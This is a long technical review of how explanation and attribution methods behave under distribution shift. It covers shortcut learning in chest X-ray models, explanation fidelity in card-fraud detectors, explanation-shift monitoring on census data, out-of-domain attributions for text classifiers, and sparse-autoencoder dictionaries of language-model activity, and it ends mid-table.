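Vision-language models, which process both images and text, may answer a question about an X-ray correctly by relying on its wording instead of the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that benchmark accuracy overstates how well medical models reason about images, because it also rewards these textual shortcuts. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) makes a similar point in its title. A heat map that only divides importance among pixels is poorly suited to detecting this problem, because some part of the image will be brightest even if the answer came from the text. An examiner can instead replace the image with another patient's and check whether the answer changes.

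These models also use older visual shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a visible drain means someone has already diagnosed it. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a finding that six vision-language models did better on X-rays with drains than on those without. It also examines one model, MedCLIP, by training 17 simple classifiers on the outputs of successive stages of its image network. It finds evidence of shortcut learning at different stages. This method can reveal where information about a shortcut becomes available in the network, but the researchers had to know about drains beforehand.

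*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a test for shortcuts that people can't see. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although doctors generally cannot point to the features that reveal it. OSCAR compares the network under examination with a balanced network, which learned the same task from data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes, and a network that predicts sex. It divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their importance to each network, and combines each network's rankings over the whole test set. If the examined network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced network's ranking can explain, the examined network may be using sex as a shortcut.

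Suppose the examined network's ranking has a correlation of 0.6 with the sex predictor's and 0.7 with the balanced network's, and those two have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The partial correlation, which removes what the balanced network explains, is

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.40

A value near zero would mean that the resemblance came from regions that are useful for diagnosis anyway. In tests on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the measures responded to the strength of the shortcut in the training data and could distinguish local shortcuts from diffuse ones. This improves on looking at maps one by one. But OSCAR needs labels for the suspected attribute, so it would miss a difference between scanners that nobody had recorded. It also depends on heat maps, so the brightness effects that Clark and colleagues found could distort it, although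 some of the distortion may cancel out because all three networks process the same images.

Tools for changing images have improved as well. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a model that makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays to identify and correct shortcuts. DeGrave's team used generated images in a similar way in 2020. Examiners in 2026 can therefore test a suspected shortcut, even an invisible one, much more thoroughly than in 2022. There is weaker evidence that these methods work for unknown shortcuts, and none of them reliably finds one that nobody has thought of.

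### What a clean heatmap rules out

A clean heat map is some evidence against a strong, local shortcut outside the highlighted area if the image contains the suspected feature and the method is known to respond to it. The reversed colour code in Clark's experiment is a reason to doubt even this evidence when the suspected feature is a dark marker. The map does not rule out a shortcut inside the highlighted area or one spread over the whole image, and it is not evidence that the prediction is correct.

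The number of maps an examiner checks also matters. In the Allen School's account, Janizek warned that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only over many. If a visible marker drives the prediction in 5% of X-rays, an examiner who looks at ten random maps will miss it about 60% of the time. With 100 maps, the chance of missing it is below 1%. Looking at more maps doesn't help detect a difference in contrast that no map can display.

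The maps are also difficult to check. A common test deletes the highlighted pixels and measures how much the prediction changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort the result, and that transformers need a different way of hiding parts of an image. Passing the test shows only that a map is faithful to the model, and the highlighted pixels may still be a shortcut.

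The marker swap is a better example to follow when testing for a suspected shortcut. The examiner changes only the suspected feature, such as a label or the contrast of the whole image, and compares the effect with that of random changes of similar size. For unsuspected shortcuts, the best available check is to test the network at hospitals with different equipment and patients, then examine the cases it gets wrong. Hospitals can also prevent the COVID-19 problem when they collect the data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution contribute both positive and negative images, so that recognising the institution no longer reveals the diagnosis.

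## Fraud and census models when the data drift

A bank can't test its fraud detector on next month's payments, whereas a hospital can test an X-ray network on another hospital's images before using it there. The bank also often learns only weeks later which payments were fraudulent. If payments drift in the meantime, the bank needs to know whether the detector still finds fraud and whether the explanations of its alerts still describe how it works.

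Ozechi examined both questions on IEEE-CIS, a dataset of 590,540 real online card payments. Wu (2026) reports in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* that the payments come from the company Vesta and cover about six months. Most features have anonymous names, so a reader can check whether an explanation is faithful to the detector but not whether it makes sense as an account of fraud.

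### Four windows of card payments

Ozechi sorted the payments by time, used the first 60% as the training period and divided the rest into four windows of 59,054 payments each. The main detector, an isolation forest, was trained on the first 60% and never updated.

An isolation forest detects unusual cases without using fraud labels. Each tree repeatedly splits the data at a random threshold on a random feature until most cases are alone. An unusual payment tends to be alone after a few splits. In the standard version, the anomaly score is 2^(−d/c), where d is the payment's average depth in the trees and c is the depth expected for a typical case. A typical payment scores 0.5, and one that needs half as many splits scores 0.71.

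The explanations came from ExIFFI, a method that reads a payment's path through the trees. At every split on the path, the feature used there earns a credit of

(training cases that reach the split) / (training cases that continue in the payment's direction)

If 200 cases reach a split on the amount and only four of them go the same way as the payment, the amount gets a credit of 50, compared with 2 if half of them do. ExIFFI adds up the credits over all trees and scales them to sum to one.

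To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced the five features with the most credit by their medians from the training period, ran the detector again and calculated

|new score − old score| / old score

A drop in the score from 0.60 to 0.58 is a relative change of 0.033. A larger change means the five features mattered more to the detector. As a control, Ozechi replaced randomly chosen features. Replacing the top feature in the explanation changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one, and replacing the top 20 changed it 12.2 times as much as replacing 20 random ones. The explanations therefore did identify influential features.

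| Window | Fraud rate | Fidelity, original detector | Fidelity, detector trained on window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.32% | 0.0349 | 0.0306 |
| 2 | 3.49% | 0.0337 | 0.0290 |
| 3 | 3.13% | 0.0327 | 0.0290 |
| 4 | 3.75% | 0.0317 | 0.0289 |

Between the first and last windows, the original detector's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Its area under the precision-recall curve fell by 46% and the fidelity of its explanations by 9.1%, but these percentages can't show which decline was more serious.

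### What lies behind the two declines

Each measure can fall for reasons unrelated to the quality it is meant to track.

The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision over all levels of recall, and it depends on how common fraud is. Even if the detector had separated fraudulent from honest payments equally well in windows 1 and 4, the lower fraud rate in window 4 would have reduced precision by up to 14%, because there were more honest payments for every fraudulent one. The fraud rate can't explain the remaining fall of at least 37%, so the detector got worse at ranking payments.

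The original detector may not have become outdated, though. Ozechi trained four more isolation forests, one on each window, and tested them all on every window. Every detector's F1 fell by 24% to 30% from window 1 to window 4, including that of the detector trained on window 4. If distance from the training data were the main cause, that detector should have done best on window 4. A likelier reason is that later frauds looked less unusual. A random forest trained with fraud labels showed no significant drop in AUC in any window, which suggests that the features still contained enough information to recognise fraud.

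Fidelity also fell by 5.6% for the detector trained on window 4, so outdated explanations alone don't account for that decline either. The original detector's top five features held about 18% of the total credit in window 1 and 17% in window 4. When credit spreads over more features, replacing five of them should change the score less, even if the explanation describes the detector perfectly. The result also depends on the payments, because replacing an amount of 900 with a median of 70 is a bigger change than replacing 90 with 70.

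Ozechi describes the drift as covariate shift because two tests showed no sign of concept drift. In the first, the random forest's AUC stayed steady. In the second, a classifier distinguished old payments from new ones with 68% to 70% accuracy, whether or not its inputs included the fraud labels. But only 3% to 4% of payments were fraudulent, so the labels could hardly have raised accuracy even if the pattern of fraud had changed.

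The paper concludes that detection metrics do not reveal a loss of fidelity, but F1 and fidelity fell together in this experiment, as Ozechi acknowledges, so a bank that watched F1 would have had a warning. A better reason to monitor fidelity separately is that the replacement test, unlike F1, does not require fraud labels, so a bank could run it on the day of the payment.

Ozechi lists the use of one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method among the study's limitations. The results show that both measures can decline over a few months of real payments, but they don't establish which generally declines first.

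### Replacement values that make impossible payments

The replacement test can also mislead because it may create payments that no customer could make. Suppose a record lists a payment of 900, a cardholder average of 100 and a ratio of 9 between them. If a researcher replaces only the payment amount with the median of 70, the record will have 70 as nine times 100.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) discusses this objection to tests that alter inputs without retraining the model. The output may change because an influential feature is gone or because the model has never seen such an input, and the test can't separate the two effects. This matters especially for an isolation forest, which is designed to react to unusual inputs. Replacing the amount with the median makes the payment look more ordinary, but a ratio that contradicts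 the new amount may make it look stranger, and the test measures only the net change.

Replacing random features only partly controls for this. Features given a lot of credit probably have extreme values, while a randomly chosen feature is usually close to its median already, so replacing it with the median changes the payment less and creates fewer contradictions.

An older remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researcher removes an explanation's highest-ranked features from all the data, retrains the model and measures its accuracy. Because the model has been retrained on the altered inputs, a drop in accuracy should reflect the missing information. But popular explanation methods often score no better on ROAR than choosing features at random, and Cai and colleagues argue that the test is at fault.

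One problem with measuring a feature's importance by retraining without it is that the new model can use a similar feature instead. In Wu's experiments on Sparkov, a synthetic dataset of card payments, a model with all the features had an average precision (a measure of ranking quality similar to the area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.930. This fell to 0.907 without the payment amount, to 0.874 without two features derived from past amounts, and to 0.336 with all three removed. Someone who removed only the amount would conclude that it hardly mattered, even if the original model relied on it heavily.

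Negative credits cause another problem for ROAR. It removes the features with the highest positive credits first, which leaves features that count strongly against the predicted class. These can also be informative, and the retrained model learns to use them. When Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the features from images in three datasets, all three explanation methods they tested looked worse than random removal.

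Cai and colleagues propose reversing the test. The researcher keeps the features that the explanation ranks highest, replaces the rest, and retrains only the last layer of the network on a tenth of the training images. Higher accuracy indicates a better explanation. This avoids much of the information leak and keeps most of the original model intact. On the same three datasets, the reversed test consistently ranked Integrated Gradients first, as its theory predicts. Cai and colleagues count this agreement as evidence for their test, so it can't serve as independent evidence for Integrated Gradients.

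An isolation forest has no last layer to retrain, so this method would not work directly on Ozechi's detector. A simpler improvement would be to replace related features together, taking the amount, average and ratio from the same real payment. That would remove the most obvious contradictions, though these values could still be unusual in combination with the remaining features.

### Reusing explanations after an update

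After a bank updates its detector, an analyst may still have explanations from the previous version on file. Ozechi tested how well these describe the new version. For each window, Ozechi trained an updated isolation forest on all payments up to that point, then replaced the five features that the original detector's explanation ranked highest and measured how much the updated detector's score changed. Ozechi compared this with the change from replacing the top five features in the updated detector's own explanation.

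In the four windows, the old explanations had 75%, 72%, 77% and 72% of the fidelity of the new ones. The features they identified still changed the score about 14 to 16 times as much as random features did. The gap between old and new explanations did not grow as the data drifted further.

A gap that is as large in the first window as in later ones may have little to do with drift. An isolation forest chooses its splits at random, so even two forests trained on the same payments will give somewhat different explanations. To measure the effect of drift, a researcher would have to subtract the gap between two such forests. The design also limited how far the detectors could diverge, because the original training period made up 86% of the data for the first update and 60% for the last. A bank that retrains only on recent months might find a larger gap.

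An analyst can use an old explanation as a hint about where to look, but the bank should generate new explanations for customers after each update.

Averages over all payments may also hide changes in the explanations that analysts read most often. Wu trained a fraud model on the first three months of the Sparkov data and tracked its SHAP values over the next 21 months. Wu scaled each month's average importances to sum to one, then measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between consecutive months. This distance is zero if the scaled importances are identical.

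| Payments explained | Average distance, fixed model | Average distance, model retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| Frauds | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 0.043 | 0.061 |

Explanations of frauds moved almost five times as much as explanations of payments in general, and retraining increased the movement in every group. Part of the difference is noise, because each month had only 258 to 592 frauds, while the samples of all payments had 2,000. When Wu reduced the samples of all payments from 5,000 to 1,000, the distance rose from 0.009 to 0.017. Extending that trend to about 400 payments gives roughly 0.025, which is still less than half the distance for frauds. The payments are synthetic, so the size of the effect may differ at a real bank, but monitoring the explanations of alerts separately takes little extra work.

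### Detecting a change before outcomes are known

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) uses changes in explanations as a signal that new data are affecting a model differently. It defines explanation shift as a difference between the distribution of explanations for a model's predictions on data like its training data and the distribution of explanations for the same model's predictions on new data.

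Their detector needs no outcomes for the new data and works as follows:

1. Calculate a SHAP vector, the list of credits for all features, for each case in a held-out sample from the original source. Label these vectors 0.
2. Calculate a SHAP vector for each new case and label it 1.
3. Train a classifier on half of the vectors to predict the label.
4. Measure its AUC on the other half.

An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish old explanations from new ones, and a higher AUC indicates explanation shift. If the classifier is a logistic regression, its coefficients also show which features' credits have changed.

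Mougan and colleagues show that comparing the inputs one feature at a time can miss a change that matters to the model. Suppose a model has learned that an outcome is the product of two features, x₁ × x₂. In the training data, the features are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. SHAP credits each feature with half of the product, and the average credit is zero.

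In the new data, each feature has the same distribution as before, but the two features now have a correlation of 0.2. A test of either feature alone can't detect this change. But the average product of the features has risen from 0 to 0.2, so the average SHAP value of each has risen from 0 to 0.1. Mougan and colleagues simulated this with 50,000 cases from each period and a boosted-tree model. Tests on the two features gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while tests on their SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

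Input monitoring can also cause false alarms. If a new browser version changes a column that a fraud model ignores, a test on that column will detect drift even though the column's SHAP value stays at zero.

Feature rankings sometimes stay stable when the inputs change. *CredWise* (2026) describes a credit-risk model whose global SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018 had a correlation of 0.9959. Over the same period, applicants' use of their revolving credit drifted from the training data, reaching 0.33 on the population stability index, a standard measure of change in a distribution. Lenders often treat anything above 0.25 as a large change.

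Such a steady ranking does not rule out explanation shift. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a linear model with two features whose values all increase by the same amount. The individual credits change, but the feature with the larger weight still comes first. A lender that monitors only the ranking would not notice if the typical reason for a refusal had changed.

### Census records from new groups and places

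Mougan and colleagues tested their detector on American census data, mostly with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In one experiment, they trained the income model only on white people and then added increasing numbers of people from another group to the new data. The model had no feature for race. A good monitoring signal should rise steadily with the new group's share, so they calculated the correlation between the two. The table gives the results with logistic regression and with XGBoost as the income model.

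| What the monitor compares | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Each input separately | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All inputs, with a classifier | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Order of feature importance | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| SHAP vectors, with a classifier | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The explanation shift detector did well, but so did the simplest test of the inputs. The new group differed from the training group in its individual features, so there was no hidden change in the correlations between features to find. A high correlation for a detector also shows only that its signal rises steadily, not how often it would raise a false alarm or how large the new group must be before anyone would notice.

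In another experiment, the researchers trained an XGBoost model on 2014 data from Californians and compared its explanations for them with its explanations for people in several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. California in 2018 was closest to the original data and Puerto Rico was furthest. Place of birth contributed most to the difference for Puerto Rico, which is plausible because most people in Puerto Rico were presumably born there, while few Californians were.

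With linear models, they also compared California in 2014 with Puerto Rico in 2018 on four prediction tasks:

| Task | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.736 |
| Employment | 0.748 |
| Same address as a year ago | 0.691 |
| Commute of more than 20 minutes | 0.791 |

Using the true-to-the-data version of SHAP instead of the true-to-the-model version changed these AUCs by less than 0.00001.

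A linear model is the least interesting case for this method, however, because its SHAP values are just the inputs on a different scale. A logistic regression can undo the scaling, so it will learn little more from the SHAP values than from the inputs, except that it will ignore features with no weight. The advantage should be larger for models that combine features. Consistent with this, Mougan and colleagues found that a new group did not affect very shallow decision trees but produced a clear explanation shift in deeper ones. A shallow tree uses few features, so most changes in the data do not affect its explanations.

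### Why an alarm does not mean lower accuracy

The census results measure how different the explanations are, not how many incomes the model gets wrong. Another example from Mougan and colleagues shows that explanations can change without any change in the model's accuracy. The outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus some noise, and the model has learned this rule exactly. In the training data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data, these ranges are swapped.

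The average credit for x₁ rises from 0 to 1, and the average credit for x₂ falls from 0 to −1. The detector will separate old from new explanations almost perfectly. But the rule still holds, so the model is as accurate as before, and the distribution of its predictions is also unchanged.

Accuracy can also fall without triggering an alarm. Suppose fraudsters start to imitate ordinary customers so well that the payments as a whole look the same as last month, but different ones are fraudulent. The inputs have the same distribution as before and the model is unchanged, so the distributions of the predictions and SHAP vectors also stay the same, and the monitors don't yet have the new outcomes. This is pure concept drift, and explanation shift can't detect it. Mougan and colleagues state that their method cannot predict a loss of performance, and they cite proofs that nobody can do so reliably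 without outcomes or assumptions about the kind of shift.

An alarm does show that the pattern of the model's feature attributions has changed. A bank could reasonably respond by checking whether its standard explanations to customers still fit and by finding the true outcomes of some recent cases.

### Experiments on the order of change

Explanation shift might still be a useful early warning if explanations usually changed before accuracy fell. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) tests this with a fixed neural network that classifies small graphs (sets of points joined by links). A separate method scores how important each link is to the network.

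In most of the simulated graphs in the positive class, the network could recognise the class from either of two patterns of links, A or B. The researchers removed A first and B later. While B remained, the network's predictions were still good, but the explanation changed, with importance moving from A to B once A was no longer useful.

The network gave a set of possible answers for each graph, and coverage is how often that set contained the right answer. The sets were calibrated for at least 90% coverage, and harm began when coverage fell clearly below that level. The table gives the median warning time over 30 runs of 130 steps each.

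| Type of drift | Steps between alarm and harm |
|---|---|
| A's links gradually thin out | 14.5 |
| A's points disappear | 13 |
| A's links move to new points | 8.5 |
| A's points disappear and irrelevant links appear | 8 |
| A and B collapse together | 0 |

The last row is a control. When the network has nothing left to fall back on, its explanation does not change before its predictions fail. The same was true of networks that had not learned to use B well. Before the drift, Szandala and Raczkowski deleted A from the graphs and measured each network's accuracy. Under gradual thinning, the 18 networks that passed a 96% threshold had a median warning time of 20.5 steps. For the other 12, the alarm typically came 3.5 steps after the harm.

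The monitor also missed some failures and caught others late. The original version tracked the loss of importance from the links that had mattered most, and it raised the alarm 14 steps too late when A's links moved to new points. The researchers then added a measure of how importance was distributed, which produced the 8.5 steps in the table. Because they added it after seeing the late alarm, that result needs a fresh test. When they added random links throughout the graphs, coverage failed in all 30 runs. The original monitor detected none of these failures, while the added measure detected 29.

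They also used real Bitcoin transactions with artificial drift. They first removed the busiest neighbours of each transaction, then gave illicit transactions the features of legal ones. The original monitor raised an alarm a median of 27 steps before accuracy fell, with no false alarms in 15 runs without drift. But the length of the warning depends partly on when the researchers scheduled the two changes. Two monitors that did not use explanations gave slightly earlier warnings, 30 and 32 steps ahead, but raised false alarms in three and two of the 15 runs without drift. The same data also include an abrupt real change, the shutdown of a darknet market, and none of the monitors that worked without labels gave a warning of it.

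A 2025 Stanford student project on image classifiers is weaker evidence for the same order. There, the overlap between attributions fell before accuracy did, but which falls first can depend on the threshold set for a drop in each.

These results are compatible with Ozechi's, where detection fell proportionally more than fidelity, because the two studies measured different things. Szandala and Raczkowski measured how much the explanations changed. Ozechi measured how well explanations described the detector at each point, which can stay high even when their content changes completely. A bank should track the content if it wants an early warning, and fidelity if it wants to know whether it can still give customers the explanations.

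Neither measure can replace checking predictions against true outcomes. If a model used to be 90% accurate, checking 400 randomly chosen recent cases will reveal a fall to 85% about nine times out of ten. A fraud model needs a larger or differently chosen sample, because 400 random payments from Ozechi's last window would include only about 15 frauds. A bank could investigate a sample of alerts to estimate precision, and a larger random sample of other payments to estimate how much fraud the detector misses.

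## Explanations of language models on unfamiliar text

A fraud detector processes the same columns every month, even if their values drift. Text has no fixed columns, so a classifier applied to a new kind of text may have to process words that were rare in its training data or signaled something else there. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested whether feature attributions still describe a text classifier outside its training domain.

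The researchers used six collections of reviews: single sentences from film reviews (SST), whole film reviews (IMDB), reviews of restaurants and other businesses (Yelp), and Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments. They trained BERT, an early language model, on one collection to predict each reviewer's opinion, then tested it on that collection and two others. Five attribution methods ranked the words of each review by their importance to the prediction.

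### Fidelity scores that rise even for random words

Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses without the highest-ranked words. Sufficiency measures how much it keeps with only those words:

comprehensiveness = (p_full − p_without) / (p_full − p_blank)

sufficiency = 1 − (p_full − p_only) / (p_full − p_blank)

Each p is the probability the model gives to its original prediction when the input is the full review, the review without the words, the words alone, or a blank. Negative differences count as zero. Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged the scores for the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

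The researchers expected fidelity to fall outside the training domain, as accuracy did. In many cases the fidelity scores rose instead, but they often also rose for a baseline that ranked the words at random. The table gives the F1 score and the comprehensiveness of three rankings. Scaled attention multiplies a word's attention weight by the gradient of that weight. DeepLift compares the activity of the network's neurons with their activity for a blank input.

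| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Random | Scaled attention | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 90.1 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| SST | IMDB | 84.3 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| SST | Yelp | 87.9 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Yelp | SST | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

A random ranking contains no information about the model, so a higher score on unfamiliar text can't mean that the ranking explains the model better. The score probably rises because the model is less sure of unfamiliar text. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.98 on a familiar review, 0.93 after a random fifth of the words is deleted, and 0.50 on a blank input. The comprehensiveness is 0.05/0.48 = 0.10. For an unfamiliar review, the confidence might start at 0.80 and fall to 0.71, which gives 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. Even if the deletion lowered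 the confidence by only 0.05 again, the score would be 0.17, because the denominator is smaller.

DeepLift's score for the Yelp model rose from 0.16 to 0.21 and 0.23 on film reviews, but its lead over random words was 0.04 in all three tests, so the higher scores don't show that the explanation improved. For the SST model, scaled attention's lead over random words grew from 0.20 to 0.31 on IMDB and 0.27 on Yelp. A smaller denominator also increases the lead, but the ratio of scaled attention's score to the random-word score rose slightly too, from 2.1 to about 2.3, so there is no sign that this explanation got worse.

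Without a baseline, an analyst might trust a ranking that is worse than chance. When the researchers tested the model for musical instruments on groceries, plain attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.22, compared with 0.27 for random words.

Scores do not always rise on unfamiliar text. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) used the same six collections and the same kind of baseline, and found higher fidelity inside the training domain than outside it, except on Yelp. In most cases, the attributions still scored higher than randomly chosen words.

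### Classifiers that select their own evidence

Some classifiers have a built-in explanation. One part of the model selects words from the text, and another predicts the outcome from those words alone. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested two such designs on the twelve combinations of a training collection and an unfamiliar test collection. In nine of them, a design called HardKuma did not score significantly below a model of the same type given the full text. The same was true of the other design, FRESH, in five combinations when it selected words by scaled attention or DeepLift.

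A lack of significant difference can mean that both models did poorly. When trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, HardKuma had an F1 of 47.2 and its full-text counterpart had 41.0. FRESH sometimes failed badly where the full-text model did well. With scaled attention, its F1 fell from 94.0 on Yelp to 59.3 on SST, where BERT with the full text scored 86.8. The built-in explanation is also only partly faithful by design, because it doesn't explain why the model selected the words it did.

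A faithful explanation can show which words a model relies on after a change of domain. One customer wrote about a musical instrument, "Work great and sound good". The models trained on music and on instruments gave the most importance to "sound good", and the one trained on groceries to "Work great". In a grocery review, the grocery model relied on "delicious" and the other two on generic praise. A shop that saw such attributions could fairly conclude that its classifier was ignoring the most specific evidence in the new reviews, even where the predictions were right.

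### A trigger word during fine-tuning

Attributions can also change while a model is learning. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracked them during fine-tuning, the stage at which a general language model learns a specific task. The experiment used two small models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, and two tasks: judging whether a film review was positive and deciding whether a sentence contained the answer to a question.

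Dhayalkar planted a shortcut by starting 80% of the training examples with an artificial word that matched the correct label. The validation examples had no such word. To track the model's reliance on this word, Dhayalkar measured its share of the total attribution in 200 training examples that contained it. The share peaked around the third of five passes through the data (epochs), while validation accuracy stayed high.

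The shortcut lowered the best validation accuracy by 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points compared with models trained without the trigger. The largest drop was from 88.9% to 84.6%. A developer who saw only the 84.6% would have no reason to be alarmed, since it is a respectable score.

The attributions would have helped this developer only if they had looked at examples with the trigger, and the validation set had none. The result would also be more convincing with a control model that had never learned the shortcut. An odd word at the start of a sentence might receive a large share of the attribution even in that model, as a watermark in a photograph might.

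Dhayalkar also proposed using explanation drift to choose when to stop training. Drift is 1 minus the rank correlation between a text's attributions in one epoch and the next, averaged over 500 fixed examples. The "reasoning stabilization point" is the first epoch where the average drift of that epoch and the next is no higher than the median for the whole run. It was epoch 3 in every run.

That consistency is less impressive than it looks. Five epochs give four drift values, for epochs 2 to 5. If drift falls every time, the median is the average of the values for epochs 3 and 4. The rule tests that same average at epoch 3, so it selects epoch 3 whether drift falls by 90% or by 1%. A developer would learn more from the drift values themselves, or from a threshold set before training.

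### Dictionaries of a model's internal activity

Word attributions don't show how a model processes a word. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers that every layer updates. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers try to rewrite the list as a combination of a few features from a sparse dictionary. They try to name each feature after the texts that activate it, such as "mentions of living rooms".

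The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. For a token's internal activity x, it calculates

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

The first line, the encoder, turns the activity into feature strengths z, and ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. D is the dictionary, and each of its columns is the direction in which one feature changes the activity. The result x̂ is a reconstruction of x. A common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

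‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The penalty is the one LASSO uses, so most features are at zero for any one token. It also causes a familiar problem. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) note in *At the Edge of Understanding* that two dictionaries trained on the same data from different starting weights contain different features, although the two sets cover much the same space.

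A dictionary learns only from the text its makers choose, which is usually a small part of what the language model has learned to process. Suppose the internal activity consists of three numbers, and the third is always zero in the dictionary's training text, so the dictionary needs no feature for it. If new text produces the activity (3, 0, 4), the best reconstruction is (3, 0, 0), which loses 16/25 = 64% of the squared activity. The language model still has the third number and can predict as accurately as before, but someone who relies on the dictionary will miss most of what the model is using.

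Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in real models in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They trained a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages. They then froze it and trained a second dictionary of 1,024 features for each new kind of text, to reconstruct what the first had missed. They did the same with a public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of variance in the model's internal activity that each dictionary reproduced.

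| Text | Qwen dictionary | Qwen dictionary with added features | Llama dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 71.9% | 71.7–71.9% | 67.2% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 66.8% |
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 55.1% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 65.7% |

The original dictionary left out much of what Qwen needed to process Russian. When the researchers replaced Qwen's activity on Russian text with the dictionary's reconstruction, the loss in predicting the next token was 4.72. With the added features, the loss was 2.06.

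The Llama dictionary did almost as well on Russian as on general text, so a dictionary can still work on a new language. Retraining the whole dictionary on the new text is a risky fix, because the dictionary may then do poorly on general text. When Koriagin and colleagues retrained the Qwen dictionary on United Nations debates, it reproduced 85.0% of the variance on the debates but only 51.5% on general text.

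### Simplified stand-ins

Another way to understand a model is to simplify part of it and study the simplified version instead. Analysts usually check this version, a kind of surrogate model, on familiar data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) checked how such models behave on unfamiliar data.

The researchers trained small language models on strings of brackets like "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The task was to predict the correct closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back. To find the partner, the model's attention mechanism compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from every earlier one. They compressed the queries and keys to a few dimensions, using methods that analysts often use to visualize them, and ran the model with the compressed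 versions.

With only four dimensions, the stand-in made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the stand-in's predictions differed considerably. An analyst who studied only the stand-in would have wrongly predicted that the original would fail on them. The compression seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer distinctions that mattered only for new patterns.

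A simplified model can also lead an analyst to overestimate the original's accuracy. In a different simplification, the researchers made the model attend only to the earlier position with the highest score. This simplified model matched the original except on strings with deeper nesting than in training, where it was slightly more accurate.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the compression on models trained to predict the next character in Java functions. The compressed models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was especially large for names already used in the same function. Compressing one attention component reduced agreement on those names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. But deeper nesting in Java caused no visible gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. The models were small,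 and the researchers simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in a large language model is uncertain.

### Realigning a dictionary with new text

If a dictionary's directions no longer match the model's activity, an analyst can try to turn them. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, developed a method that does this without retraining. It starts by finding the directions in which the model is most active on the new text and comparing them with the dictionary's main directions. The mismatch is

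gap = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖

where each Π is a projection, a matrix that keeps the part of the activity lying in the chosen directions and removes the rest.

In the simplest case, there is one main direction on each side. If the two are 30° apart, the gap is √2 × sin 30° = 0.71. The dictionary's direction then misses sin² 30° = 25% of the activity, which is half the square of the gap. Lim and colleagues prove that, in general, the avoidable loss lies between two fixed multiples of the squared gap.

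Their method has two steps:

1. Rotate the dictionary so that its main directions match those of the new text, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least.
2. Adjust the features' directions to reconstruct the new activity better, with penalties for moving away from the rotated dictionary and from the new text's main directions.

The encoder stays the same, so a given text activates the same features with the same strengths as before. Only the effect attributed to each feature changes. The method needs about 2,000 samples of internal activity and no labels. In tests on two older language models, it took half a second for GPT-2 Small, compared with about 39 minutes for full retraining, and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, compared with about four hours.

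Lim and colleagues used three kinds of unfamiliar text: web pages published after the models' training data ended (FineWeb), company financial filings (Edgar) and prompts designed to make models invent facts (HaluEval). They removed the 32 most important features and measured how much the score of the model's prediction fell. The table gives the results for transcoders, a type of dictionary that reconstructs a layer's output from its input. A higher number means a more faithful explanation.

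| Model and text | Original dictionary | Best method with training on new data | Realigned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, FineWeb | 1.017 | 1.476 | 1.494 |
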